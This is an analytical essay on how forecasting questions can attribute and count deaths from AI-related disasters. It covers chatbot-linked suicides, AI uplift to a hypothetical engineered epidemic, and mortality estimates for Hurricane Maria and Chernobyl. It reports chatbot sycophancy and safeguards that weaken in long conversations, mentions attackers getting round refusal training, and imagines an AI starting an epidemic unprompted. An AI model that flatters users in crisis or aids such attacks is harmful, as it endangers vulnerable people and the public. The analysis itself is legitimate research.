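OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week.

The figure is alarming, but by itself it is no evidence that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. It would be the same if ChatGPT had driven all those people to despair, or if they had all been in despair already and had gone to it for help. There is no comparison with similar people who did not use a chatbot. The figure might even rise if the product improved, because people in a crisis would be more willing to confide in it. (It is also hard to measure, since OpenAI has to detect rare conversations among a huge number of others.)

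A growing list of suicides that followed distressing conversations with ChatGPT can't show how many of them the chatbot caused, because some would have happened anyway. The plaintiffs' petition for coordination, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), cites a figure of 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If these users had the same risk as everyone else and ChatGPT had no effect on them, about 9,500 would still die by suicide in a year, or 26 a day, and some would leave behind distressing conversations. This doesn't make any family's account less likely to be true.

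Suppose 1,000 users of a chatbot die by suicide in a year, and researchers know exactly how much the chatbot changes the risk. The formula for the probability of causation gives very different results for three similar values of the relative risk.

| Relative risk | Deaths expected without the chatbot | Probability of causation | Deaths added on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,111 | Formula gives less than zero | −111 |
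| 1.0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 833 | 1/6 | 167 |

At a relative risk of 1.2, 167 of the 1,000 people who died would otherwise have survived the year, but the figures can't be used to identify them. Each of the 1,000 has a one-in-six chance of being among the 167, so a court that heard their cases one by one would rule for the company every time, as it would with the hospital patients.

Chat logs can improve on this. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people left logs in which the chatbot plainly encouraged them, and that experts put the probability of causation in those cases at 80%. Those cases would account for about 40 of the 167 deaths. The other 127 would be among the remaining 950 people, each with about a 13% probability that the chatbot caused their death. It would still be impossible to identify most of the victims, because a log doesn't show what the person would have done without the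 chatbot.

At 0.9, the chatbot prevents 111 more deaths than it causes, but it may still cause some. For example, it could cause 100 and prevent 211. So even if OpenAI showed that ChatGPT lowers the suicide rate, the Raines could still be right about their son.

This makes chatbots harder to judge than self-driving cars. Investigators can examine each crash and count those the software caused, even if the fleet saves lives overall. With suicides, population statistics show only the difference between deaths caused and deaths prevented. If a forecasting question counts the deaths a chatbot caused without subtracting those it prevented, there may be no way to find the true number, beyond identifying the clearest individual cases.

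### What researchers have measured

Much of the research tests what chatbots write, because that is easy. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide. They also put each question 100 times to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. None of the chatbots directly answered any question in the highest risk category. In the middle categories, they did not meaningfully distinguish between higher-risk and lower-risk questions.

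In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (2025), Pichowicz and colleagues posed as a person at growing risk of suicide in messages to 29 chatbots. They rated none of the chatbots' responses adequate and almost half inadequate. In the October post, OpenAI reported better results, saying that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version.

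All these tests used models that companies have since replaced. The first also used single questions, while Adam Raine used ChatGPT for months. None of the tests can measure how a reply changes what a real person does.

Randomised trials can measure how chatbots affect people, but the existing ones are far too small to detect an effect on deaths. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, assigned 210 adults to four weeks with a purpose-built therapy chatbot or to a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell more in the chatbot group. This is good evidence that some chatbots can help some people, though staff monitored the conversations, and nobody does that for ordinary ChatGPT users. At the general American suicide rate, one would expect about 0.002 suicides among 210 people in four weeks. Even if these volunteers had 50 times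 the usual risk, the trial would most likely have seen none.

*Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) searched the notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, for example by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be much higher, because staff record chatbot use only if it comes up. It could also be lower, because patients may use chatbots more when they are getting worse. The study had no comparison group, so it can't give a relative risk.

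None of these studies shows whether the relative risk of suicide is nearer to 0.9 or to 1.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.2 at the usual level of statistical significance, a study would have to record about 940 suicides among users and non-users combined. At American suicide rates, researchers would have to follow around six million people for a year.

Size alone would not be enough, because people who confide in chatbots may differ from people who don't. For example, if severe depression made suicide ten times as likely, and 8% of users but only 5% of non-users were severely depressed, the relative risk would be almost 1.2 even if the chatbot had no effect on anybody. Researchers can adjust for depression that doctors have recorded, but many cases are never recorded.

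A company could solve this problem better than outside researchers. Developers often release an update to a random share of users first, so those users otherwise differ from the rest only by chance. The company, or someone it trusted with the data, could compare deaths in the two groups fairly if it could link accounts to death records. This would raise serious privacy issues, and a company defending lawsuits has an obvious reason not to do it.

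### One model version and many deaths

According to the plaintiffs' petition, all eight original cases concern the same version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, and harm that arose in or after April 2025. Five of the eight involve a death. The lawyers said they were investigating dozens of other possible claims, so the number of alleged deaths could plausibly reach 100 one day.

A California court coordinates suits only if they share questions of fact or law, so the plaintiffs had a reason to stress what the cases have in common. The judge granted coordination for efficiency and did not find that one defect caused all the harm.

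Sharing a model version isn't enough for deaths to count under a same-source rule. GPT-4o was a general-purpose model that could fail in many ways. One person might die because it missed signs of danger, and another because it agreed with a delusion. A better test, which worked for the two Boeing crashes, is whether a single repair would have prevented all the deaths.

At least two problems could be such a fault. One is that safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, which OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most*. The other is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. Adam Raine had died two weeks earlier, so the update cannot have caused his death, although the plaintiffs allege that the model was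 already sycophantic by design.

Which deaths count as part of the same disaster depends on the fault used to define it. The killing of Suzanne Adams could belong with some of the suicides if the fault is that a chatbot agrees with whatever a user believes, but not if the fault is that a safeguard against self-harm fails in long conversations.

Scattered deaths linked to one model version can count as a single disaster, but only if somebody identifies the particular behaviour that led to them. The distance between them doesn't matter, just as it didn't for two planes that crashed on different continents. On the public evidence, the GPT-4o cases do not yet qualify, because the plaintiffs blame several features at once, including memory, a human-like manner, flattery and constant availability, and no court has decided whether any of these caused a death.

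Deaths that can be detected only statistically could satisfy the rule more easily than the deaths in the lawsuits do. Suppose a company gives an update to a randomly chosen half of its users, and over the next year 1,000 people in that half die by suicide, against 833 in the other half. The update is the only systematic difference between the two groups, so it caused the 167 extra deaths, even though nobody can identify which deaths those were. A question with a threshold of 100 deaths should count them, and its criteria should specify that a credible estimate is enough.

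The numbers in both halves would vary somewhat by chance, so the estimate has a margin of error. The 95% range for the extra deaths runs from about 80 to 250, and the chance that the true number is above 100 is roughly 94%. A resolver who needs the answer to be more likely than not should therefore resolve the question Yes, while one who requires 95% confidence should resolve it No.

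## A pandemic begun by people with AI help

Most of the deaths in the chatbot lawsuits happened one or two at a time. A chatbot could contribute to far more deaths if it helped somebody start an epidemic. No such case is known, but few other kinds of misuse could kill 100,000 people. The definitions also differ more on this case than on almost any other.

### One epidemic, four kinds of help

Suppose that an epidemic kills 200,000 people in a year and that investigators learn exactly how it began. Four versions of the story differ only in what the AI did:

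1. The AI is a search tool. An attacker asks it to find published articles and does everything else alone. An ordinary search engine would have found the same articles.
2. The AI is an expert adviser. The attacker has a plan but lacks the skill to carry it out, and for months the AI answers questions and explains each failure.
3. The AI is the planner. The attacker tells it only that many people should die, then follows its directions.
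4. The AI acts without instruction. Nobody wants an epidemic, but a system that a company uses for ordinary research starts one on its own initiative.

| Definition | First step that counts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's AI incident | 1, arguably | "Use" includes misuse, and the link may be indirect |
| Harm described in SB 53 | 2 | The law lists expert-level help with a biological weapon but excludes public information |
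| AI blamed for 1,000 deaths | 2 or 3 | Somebody must publish a finding that AI was "a primary cause" |
| Eterevsky's market | 3 | The AI must do the planning |
| ScroogeMcDuck's markets | Unclear before 4 | AI must be the main cause |
| Metaculus's malfunction questions | 4 | The rules exclude events that a human ordered |
| Rogue AI market | 4 | The rules exclude AI that is only a tool or assistant |
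| Carlini's question | 4 | Before that, the attacker is at fault |

Two of these questions would miss most or all of the deaths even at the fourth step. Manifold's rogue AI market requires a million deaths, so 200,000 would not be enough on their own. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, the market based on Carlini's question, counts only deaths within three days. If people died at a steady rate, that would be about 1,600 of the 200,000, though it would be more at the epidemic's peak.

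ScroogeMcDuck's three factors for an AI-designed pathogen are of limited use here because two of them concern a laboratory's carelessness, and this pandemic starts with an attack.

Read literally, Metaculus's rules could have the odd result of counting the deaths when the AI gave advice but not when it planned the whole attack. At the second step, the attacker only asks the AI questions and never orders it to cause anything. If the developer trained the model to refuse such questions and the attacker got round the training, the model malfunctioned, because it behaved in a way its developer did not intend. Few resolvers would accept this reading, and most would probably say that the attacker, not the malfunction, precipitated the epidemic.

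The boundary between the second and third steps is also not always clear. Eterevsky's Manifold market excludes an AI that is only a research assistant, but an attacker might begin with a plan, run into trouble, and start asking the AI what to do next. After a few hundred answers, most of the plan would have come from the AI, even though each answer was only advice.

A more serious problem is that the four steps rank how much control the AI had, not how much difference it made. A retired specialist who could have planned the attack alone might leave the planning to an AI out of laziness. A novice who would have failed without the AI's advice might stay in control throughout. Eterevsky's rule counts the specialist's attack and leaves out the novice's, although only the novice needed the AI.

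### Uplift

Researchers call the extra chance of success that AI gives somebody its uplift. If an attacker would succeed with probability p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. For an attack that did succeed, the probability that it would have failed without AI is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

This is the probability-of-causation formula again, with p₁/p₀ as the relative risk. If AI raises the novice's chance from 1% to 10%, the uplift is nine percentage points and the probability of causation is 90%. If it raises the specialist's chance from 60% to 63%, the probability of causation is about 5%.

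As before, the formula gives only a minimum, because AI can ruin an attack that would otherwise have worked, for example by giving bad advice. The formula also leaves out people who would never have tried without AI, unless p₀ includes the chance that they would have tried.

Uplift also depends on which alternative the AI's help is compared with. Suppose five companies' chatbots would all have given the novice the same advice. Without the chosen chatbot, the novice would have used another, so no single chatbot gave any uplift. Compared with a world without such chatbots, the uplift is nine points. A question about AI disasters should use the second comparison, or AI would become harder to blame as dangerous models became more common. A suitable rule would count deaths if the attack would probably have failed without help from any AI system.

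The most direct evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% finished all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group with AI. If the groups were about equal in size, that is five people compared with four, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, but it would probably have detected a fivefold increase.

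The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters predicted best and virologists worst, though the groups were small.

Models have improved since then. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, while models from 2026 are more accurate. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all 13 models tested scored between 48% and 61% on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, compared with 31% for human experts. These scores don't measure uplift, because answering questions is much easier than getting a novice to succeed in a laboratory. But the 2025 trial probably understates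 how much current models could help a novice.

### Four epidemics in five

Nobody can measure p₀ and p₁ for an unknown attacker, so forecasters estimate the risk for the whole world instead. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate, published in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

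Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already reached it by April 2025.

The two forecasts imply that

(1.5 − 0.3) / 1.5 = 80%

of such epidemics would be due to the added capability.

There are reasons to think the true share could be higher or lower. The 0.3% is an overall forecast, so it already includes some chance that AI would pass the test. If an expert put that chance at 10%, the risk without the capability would be x, where

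0.3 = 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × x

This gives x = 0.17, and the share rises to 89%. But a world in which AI passes the test may also have better laboratory tools and more people who know how to use them. The experts' higher forecast is for that world as a whole, so some of the rise may not be due to AI's performance on virology problems.

The survey's sample may also be skewed. *There is minimal quality data on expert concern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that only 3% of the about 1,500 experts the Institute invited finished the survey, which could take up to 15 hours. People who spend that long on a survey about AI and epidemics may worry about them more than their colleagues do. But that would probably raise both forecasts, so it might not change the ratio much.

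The later survey that Parry and colleagues describe is stronger evidence against taking the 80% literally. Its 77 respondents answered after o3 had passed the test, and their median forecast was 0.3%. If the earlier forecasts had held up, we would expect a median near 1.5%, even without the outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage that this question also counted. When 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the results of Active Site's trial, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These were different people from the first group, so their answers don't prove that the first group was wrong, but they give no sign that forecasts rose fivefold once the condition came true.

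Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it. Assuming that result, the median forecast of the risk of an outbreak rose to 0.7%. The table compares the shares these forecasts imply with estimates from Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which modelled only epidemics begun by individuals or very small groups.

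| Forecast | Yearly risk without the capability | Yearly risk with it | Share due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts, 2025 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 80% |
| Fivefold uplift in a future trial | 0.3% | 0.7% | 57% |
| Righetti's model | 0.15% | 1.0% | 85% |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 83% |

In the imagined trial, AI would account for 80% of the novices' successes but only 57% of the outbreaks. The lower figure makes sense because "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, and many of the ways an outbreak could start involve trained staff. Despite their apparent agreement, the three figures of 80% or more are not fully independent, because the Institute helped Righetti run a survey. They are also very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the annual risk with AI is 0.15% to 13%.

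An epidemic can be due to both AI and another cause, so the shares due to each can add up to more than 100%. The Institute's experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts produce a known virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies and suppliers of genetic material also adopted certain safeguards. By the same arithmetic, 76% of the epidemics in the first case would be due to AI and 68% to the lack of safeguards. A person asked to name the primary cause could fairly blame either the AI or the governments that had not required the safeguards.

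### From the average to one outbreak

Suppose the 80% is exactly right, and 100 such epidemics happen in worlds like ours. Eighty of them would not have happened without the added capability. But a resolver has to rule on one epidemic, and the average is useful only while nobody knows how that one began. The probability of causation is zero if it began with an accident at a laboratory that never used AI, and close to one if it began with a novice who relied on an AI at every stage.

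Investigators might not know for a long time whether an AI system helped someone start a pandemic. An attacker can run a downloaded model on a private computer, where no company keeps a record of the conversation. A company may have deleted its logs, and the attacker may be dead or unknown. Even with complete logs, investigators could not tell how far the attacker would have got alone.

An untraced epidemic should not resolve Yes just because the average, 80%, is more than half. American courts that accept a relative risk above 2 do reason from averages in much this way, and here the relative risk is 5. But the resolver would be answering Yes without any evidence that the culprits had used AI, and the forecasters' own opinion of the risk would help decide whether their forecasts came true.

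The average may not apply to unsolved epidemics, since some culprits are easier to find than others. Suppose investigators solve three quarters of the 80 epidemics that depended on AI, because novices make mistakes, but only a quarter of the other 20, because the specialists and governments behind them hide their involvement. That leaves 20 unsolved epidemics that depended on AI and 15 that did not, so the probability that an unsolved epidemic depended on AI is 20/35, or 57%. If investigators instead solved 85% of the epidemics that depended on AI, 12 of those would remain unsolved, and the probability would fall to 12/27, or 44%.

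### What 20 million deaths did not settle

COVID-19 is strong evidence that governments and scientists may not establish the cause of a disaster, even one that kills millions. It killed an estimated 20 million people, according to The Express Tribune's *WHO says all Covid origin theories still open*, and experts still disagree about whether the virus passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

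The World Health Organization set up an advisory group, SAGO, to examine the question. Its 27 experts worked for more than three years and reported in June 2025 that "the weight of available evidence" suggests that the virus came from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, but they gave no probability. WHO (2025) said that all hypotheses must remain open because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories.

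American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of Covid-19. In a declassified summary from 2023, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, favoured natural infection from an animal. They had earlier said their confidence in this view was low. The FBI favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy did so with low confidence. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it also favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence. Two months later, German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had in 2020 put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80% to 95%.

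"Low confidence" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the conclusion. An agency may think a leak is more likely than not while admitting that its information is thin or hard to corroborate. A resolver could use such a judgement to choose the more likely answer, but not as a firm finding. The investigators also have not all seen the same evidence. WHO's director-general said that neither WHO nor SAGO had been given access to other governments' intelligence reports, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

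The dispute has become more political over time. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin, a much firmer position than the CIA's. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released hundreds of pages of documents and accused Anthony Fauci, a former government health adviser, of steering the agencies away from the laboratory theory, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory*.

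A deliberate attack might be easier to trace than an accident, since attackers sometimes boast or leave equipment behind. But investigators would have more to establish. With COVID-19 they disagree about a single step, how the virus first reached people. To attribute an epidemic to AI, they would also have to show that the culprits used AI and that the attack would have failed without it. Suppose a resolver is 70% sure that somebody released the pathogen on purpose. If so, the resolver is 80% sure that the attacker used AI, and, if that is also true, 80% sure that the attacker needed it. The probability of all three is

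0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 45%

Each claim is likely, but a resolver who needs the whole account to be more likely than not should answer No.

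## Counting deaths that continue after the event

Even if everyone agreed that an AI system had caused a disaster, someone would still have to count the deaths, some of which might occur long after the event. No AI failure has yet caused a long series of deaths after the event, so this section uses two analogies that did not involve AI: Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017, and the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. They are useful because researchers have estimated the death toll of each in several ways and reached very different totals.

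### Direct and indirect deaths

Disaster victims are usually counted from death certificates. *A Reference Guide for Certification of Deaths* (2017), from the CDC, the American public health agency, distinguishes two kinds of disaster death. A direct death results from the forces of the disaster or their immediate consequences, such as flying debris or a collapsing building. An indirect death results from unsafe or unhealthy conditions around the disaster, as when somebody runs a generator indoors during a power cut and dies of carbon monoxide poisoning, or a kidney patient dies because they cannot get to dialysis. The guide suggests a but-for test that includes deaths the disaster hastened, and it says a disaster-related death may come months or years after the event.

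*A Framework for Assessing Mortality and Morbidity After Large-Scale Disasters* (National Academies, 2020) proposes a further category, "partially attributable", for deaths that the disaster more likely than not contributed to but that nobody can definitely tie to it. One example is the death of a former drug user who relapses after a storm and overdoses.

If an AI failure shut down a power grid, nearly all the deaths would be indirect, because a blackout has no physical force, such as wind or water, that kills people directly. CDC classes deaths from the loss of a service as indirect, even when a patient dies because a home ventilator loses power. A forecasting question that counted only direct deaths could therefore resolve No after a blackout that killed thousands.

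### Three totals for one hurricane

Hurricane Maria reached Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and knocked out the entire electrical grid. By early December the official death toll was 64, and it stayed there for more than eight months.

George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, commissioned by the island's governor, explains that this figure was low mainly because the conventions counted only direct deaths. Most doctors had no formal training in filling out death certificates. Some were reluctant to link a death to the hurricane because the judgement seemed subjective and they worried about liability.

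Excess deaths avoid the need for anyone to judge individual cases:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

Puerto Rico registered 16,608 deaths from September 2017 to February 2018. Researchers at George Washington University used earlier death records to estimate that 13,633 people would have died in those months without Hurricane Maria. The difference is 2,975 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,658 to 3,290.

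The result depends heavily on the expected number of deaths. Puerto Rico's population fell by about 8% between September and February because people left after the storm, and fewer residents should mean fewer deaths. The university's model adjusted for this. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, instead subtracted the deaths in the same months a year earlier and got 1,650 excess deaths, even though their period was almost three weeks longer. The university's method is better because deaths among people who have left the island are not counted there. But the right correction also depends on who left, since a student who leaves lowers the expected number much less than a pensioner does.

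*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households about deaths in the family, because the government had stopped sharing death records. The survey found 38 deaths between the hurricane and the end of December, which implied a death rate 62% higher than in the same period of 2016. For the whole island, that came to 4,645 excess deaths, with a 95% interval of 793 to 8,498. The families attributed about a third of the deaths after the hurricane to delayed or interrupted medical care.

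The interval is so wide because the survey found only 38 deaths. The households had 9,522 members, so each member represented about 350 people on the island, and three fewer deaths would have lowered the estimate by about 1,000. Harvard FXB Center's *Hurricane Maria Mortality Study FAQ* (2018) answers the question of whether 4,645 people died by giving the interval and noting that 4,645 falls in the middle of it.

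The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. For September to December, the university's estimate is 2,098, which is less than half of Harvard's estimate but well within Harvard's interval. The university's figure deserves more weight because it comes from all registered deaths. Its small flaw is that it covers all of September, so it includes any deaths from Hurricane Irma, which struck about two weeks before Maria.

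### A threshold of 1,000 deaths

Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether Maria would kill at least 1,000 people. The table shows how the question would resolve under each estimate.

| Estimate | Deaths counted until | Central figure | 95% interval | Answer on central figure | Answer on lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official count before 28 August 2018 | Not specified | 64 | None | No | – |
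| George Washington University | October 2017 | 1,271 | 1,154 to 1,383 | Yes | Yes |
| George Washington University | December 2017 | 2,098 | 1,872 to 2,315 | Yes | Yes |
| George Washington University | February 2018 | 2,975 | 2,658 to 3,290 | Yes | Yes |
| Harvard survey | December 2017 | 4,645 | 793 to 8,498 | Yes | No |
| Harvard survey, adjusted | December 2017 | 5,740 | 1,506 to 9,889 | Yes | Yes |

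The adjustment in the last row accounts for people who lived alone. If they died, nobody was left in the household to answer the survey.

On 28 August 2018, Puerto Rico's governor raised the official death toll of Hurricane Maria from 64 to 2,975 (Associated Press, *Hurricane's death toll in Puerto Rico put at nearly 3,000*, 2018). A forecasting question that used the official count, with a threshold between those figures, would have resolved No the day before and Yes the day after, although nobody had died of the hurricane in between. Well-informed people already knew that the old figure was wrong. In June, the fact-checking site Snopes (2018) had judged it fairly certain that at least 1,000 people had died. Earlier in August, the government had told Congress that the toll was much higher but left the official total unchanged (KFF Health News, *Puerto Rico’s Governor Acknowledges Hurricane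 Maria Official Death Toll Was Nearly 3,000*).

Under Harvard's unadjusted lower bound, the question resolves No because 793 is below 1,000. But if the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the same survey implies about a 97% chance that the true number was above 1,000. Using the lower end of a 95% interval requires a 97.5% probability that the true number is above the threshold. A resolver who only needs the answer to be more likely than not should use the central figure.

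A question with a threshold of 3,000 deaths would have been much harder to resolve, because the official toll is 25 short of that and the university's interval implies about a 44% chance that the true number was at least 3,000. Cowan and colleagues cite a review that put the excess at 3,000 to 3,500 by early spring. No choice of bound can remove this kind of doubt, but a question still has a definite answer if it specifies in advance which estimate will be used.

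### Chernobyl's projected deaths

The Chernobyl explosion and acute radiation sickness killed 30 workers within months, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Chernobyl at 40*. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), a press release about a study by UN agencies and the three worst-affected countries, states that experts had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation by mid-2005. It projects an eventual total of up to 4,000, of which about 3,940 are a statistical estimate of deaths from cancer and leukaemia. Nobody can link most of these estimated deaths to a particular person.

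The simplest form of the calculation is

projected deaths = people exposed × average dose × risk per unit of dose

The usual assumption, called the linear no-threshold model, is that halving the dose halves the risk and that no dose is completely safe. Under this model, a tiny dose to hundreds of millions of people can cause more deaths than a large dose to a few thousand. IARC's *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (2018), a briefing from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, compares projections for three populations. Each population includes most or all of the people in the row above. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv).

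| Population | People | Average dose | Projected cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas | 600,000 | 66 mSv | 4,000 |
| The same, plus people in other contaminated areas | About 6 million | 14 mSv | 9,000 |
| Most of Europe | About 570 million | 0.5 mSv | 16,000 |

The first two projections come from the same 1996 paper. According to Scientific American, the 2005 press release presented the 4,000 figure as a new number from more than 100 scientists, although the paper had seven authors. Two resolvers could both cite that paper and give opposite answers to a question about 5,000 deaths.

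The risk per unit of dose also matters. According to The News International, a report called TORCH-2016 projected 40,000 deaths by multiplying a collective dose of 400,000 person-sieverts (the number of people times their average dose) by a 10% risk of fatal cancer per sievert. IARC's figures for Europe imply a collective dose of about 285,000 person-sieverts and a risk of roughly 5.6% per sievert. TORCH-2016's total is 2.5 times IARC's because its collective dose is about 1.4 times as high and its risk per sievert about 1.8 times as high. Part of the difference in dose may come from the area each estimate covers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* adds 64,000 person-sieverts for people outside Europe, which would mean another 6,400 deaths at a 10% risk.

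Nobody knows whether the model holds at such low doses. Over 20 years, the average European received 0.5 mSv from Chernobyl and about 20 mSv from natural sources. If doses as small as 0.5 mSv do no harm, most of the deaths far from the plant would disappear from the projection. IARC's 95% interval for projected deaths in Europe is 6,700 to 38,000. According to the UN Information Service, the UN's scientific committee on radiation declined to project numbers for people with low doses because of "unacceptable uncertainties in the predictions".

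The Health Physics Society compares the UN agencies' figure with Greenpeace's estimate of 93,000 fatal cancers from Chernobyl. Greenpeace's estimate is probably too high because it used cancer statistics from Belarus. IARC found that cancer rates across Europe had begun to rise before the accident, and that the faster rise in the most contaminated regions seemed mainly due to better diagnosis and record-keeping. Thyroid cancer in people exposed as children is the clear exception.

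### Observed and projected deaths

To estimate Hurricane Maria's death toll in Puerto Rico, researchers compared the deaths that occurred with an estimate of how many would have happened anyway. The observed total was 22% higher than expected, a gap too large to miss. For Chernobyl, researchers instead used radiation doses to calculate how many deaths to expect, and it may never be possible to check the result against death records.

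About a quarter of the 600,000 most exposed people, or 150,000, would die of cancer without the accident, and 4,000 more deaths would raise that total by only about 3%. Chance alone would rarely move the total by even 1,000, so researchers could detect the increase if they knew the expected number exactly. But they would have to know it to within 3% over several decades in which smoking, drinking and medical care all changed. Across Europe, they could not reliably detect the increase even if they knew the expected number exactly. IARC's estimate of 16,000 deaths is about 0.01% of all expected cancer deaths there, which implies a total of some 160 million, and chance alone could move that total by 25,000 in either direction.

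Most of the projected harm also comes after the first 20 years. IARC's models predict about 41,000 cancer cases by 2065, but only about 5,000 of them in those first 20 years. A forecasting question that stopped counting then would leave out nearly nine in ten of the cases.

### A blackout in December

Suppose an AI system running a power grid fails on 10 December 2039 and leaves five million people without reliable electricity for weeks. Doctors mention the blackout on 90 death certificates. Researchers later estimate 800 excess deaths by the end of December and 1,800 (with an interval of 1,300 to 2,300) by the end of March 2040. The forecasting question is whether an AI disaster will kill at least 1,000 people before 2040.

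The question resolves No if deaths are counted from death certificates. If excess deaths are counted instead, it resolves No if the victims must have died before 2040, but Yes if only the failure had to begin before then. Manifold's clause about the "best available estimate" of ongoing deaths doesn't specify which of these totals to use.

Counting the later deaths seems better. The blackout caused them, and a rule that excluded them would make the same failure count for less in December than in June. Forecasters would then have to lower their probabilities for the last months before the deadline, even if AI was no safer. The question should be whether the disaster will begin before 2040, because many readers would take "kill before 2040" to mean that the deaths must also occur before then.

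The criteria also need a date after which deaths no longer count. The National Academies found too little research to say how long officials should track deaths after a disaster, so any limit is partly arbitrary, but it can change the answer. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* counts deaths only in the month of a storm and the month after. For Maria, that means through October, and the university's estimate for that period was 1,271. Manifold's market on AI killing more than 5% of humans requires the deaths to fall within three months. A similar limit would have included roughly 2,100 of Maria's 2,975 excess deaths but only the first few dozen at Chernobyl.

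Counting deaths over a longer period can make the estimate less accurate. If a flu epidemic kills 900 people in the same region that winter, a simple comparison with earlier years would include those deaths in the blackout's toll. Researchers could correct for this by comparing the region with neighbouring ones that had the flu but kept their power. Excess deaths can also fall as the period grows, because people whose deaths the blackout hastened by only a few weeks would have died within the longer period anyway. A one-year limit would include most deaths from a blackout without adding many years of unrelated changes.

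Some AI failures could resemble Chernobyl more than Hurricane Maria. Suppose an AI system disables a hospital network's records and delays cancer treatment for 20,000 patients. The delay will cause 200 deaths if it lowers each patient's chance of surviving the next ten years by one percentage point, but 60 if it lowers that chance by 0.3 points. Thousands of these patients would die of cancer within ten years anyway, so the death records may never show which figure is right. If the threshold for a disaster is 100 deaths, whether this failure counts would depend on the researchers' assumption about the delay's effect.

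A question should therefore state whether projected deaths count. Excluding them is usually safer, because otherwise the answer can depend on which model the resolver chooses, but the question will then miss slow disasters. A writer who wants to include slow disasters should specify in advance the population, such as "everyone whose treatment the failure delayed", and the method for estimating deaths.

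Resolution criteria that cover these points could read:

> This question resolves Yes if an AI failure that begins before 1 January 2040 causes at least 1,000 direct or indirect deaths within twelve months of its start. If researchers have published excess-death estimates by 1 January 2043, the resolver uses the central figure from the estimate with the most complete death records. Otherwise, the resolver uses the official count on that date. Projections of later deaths do not count.

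The December blackout would resolve Yes under this wording if the twelve-month estimate stayed above 1,000. The wording allows three years for evidence because estimates take time. The university's report on Maria came out 23 days before the first anniversary of the hurricane, so a resolver who had to decide after eleven months would still have had an official toll of 64.

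## Who decides whether the disaster happened

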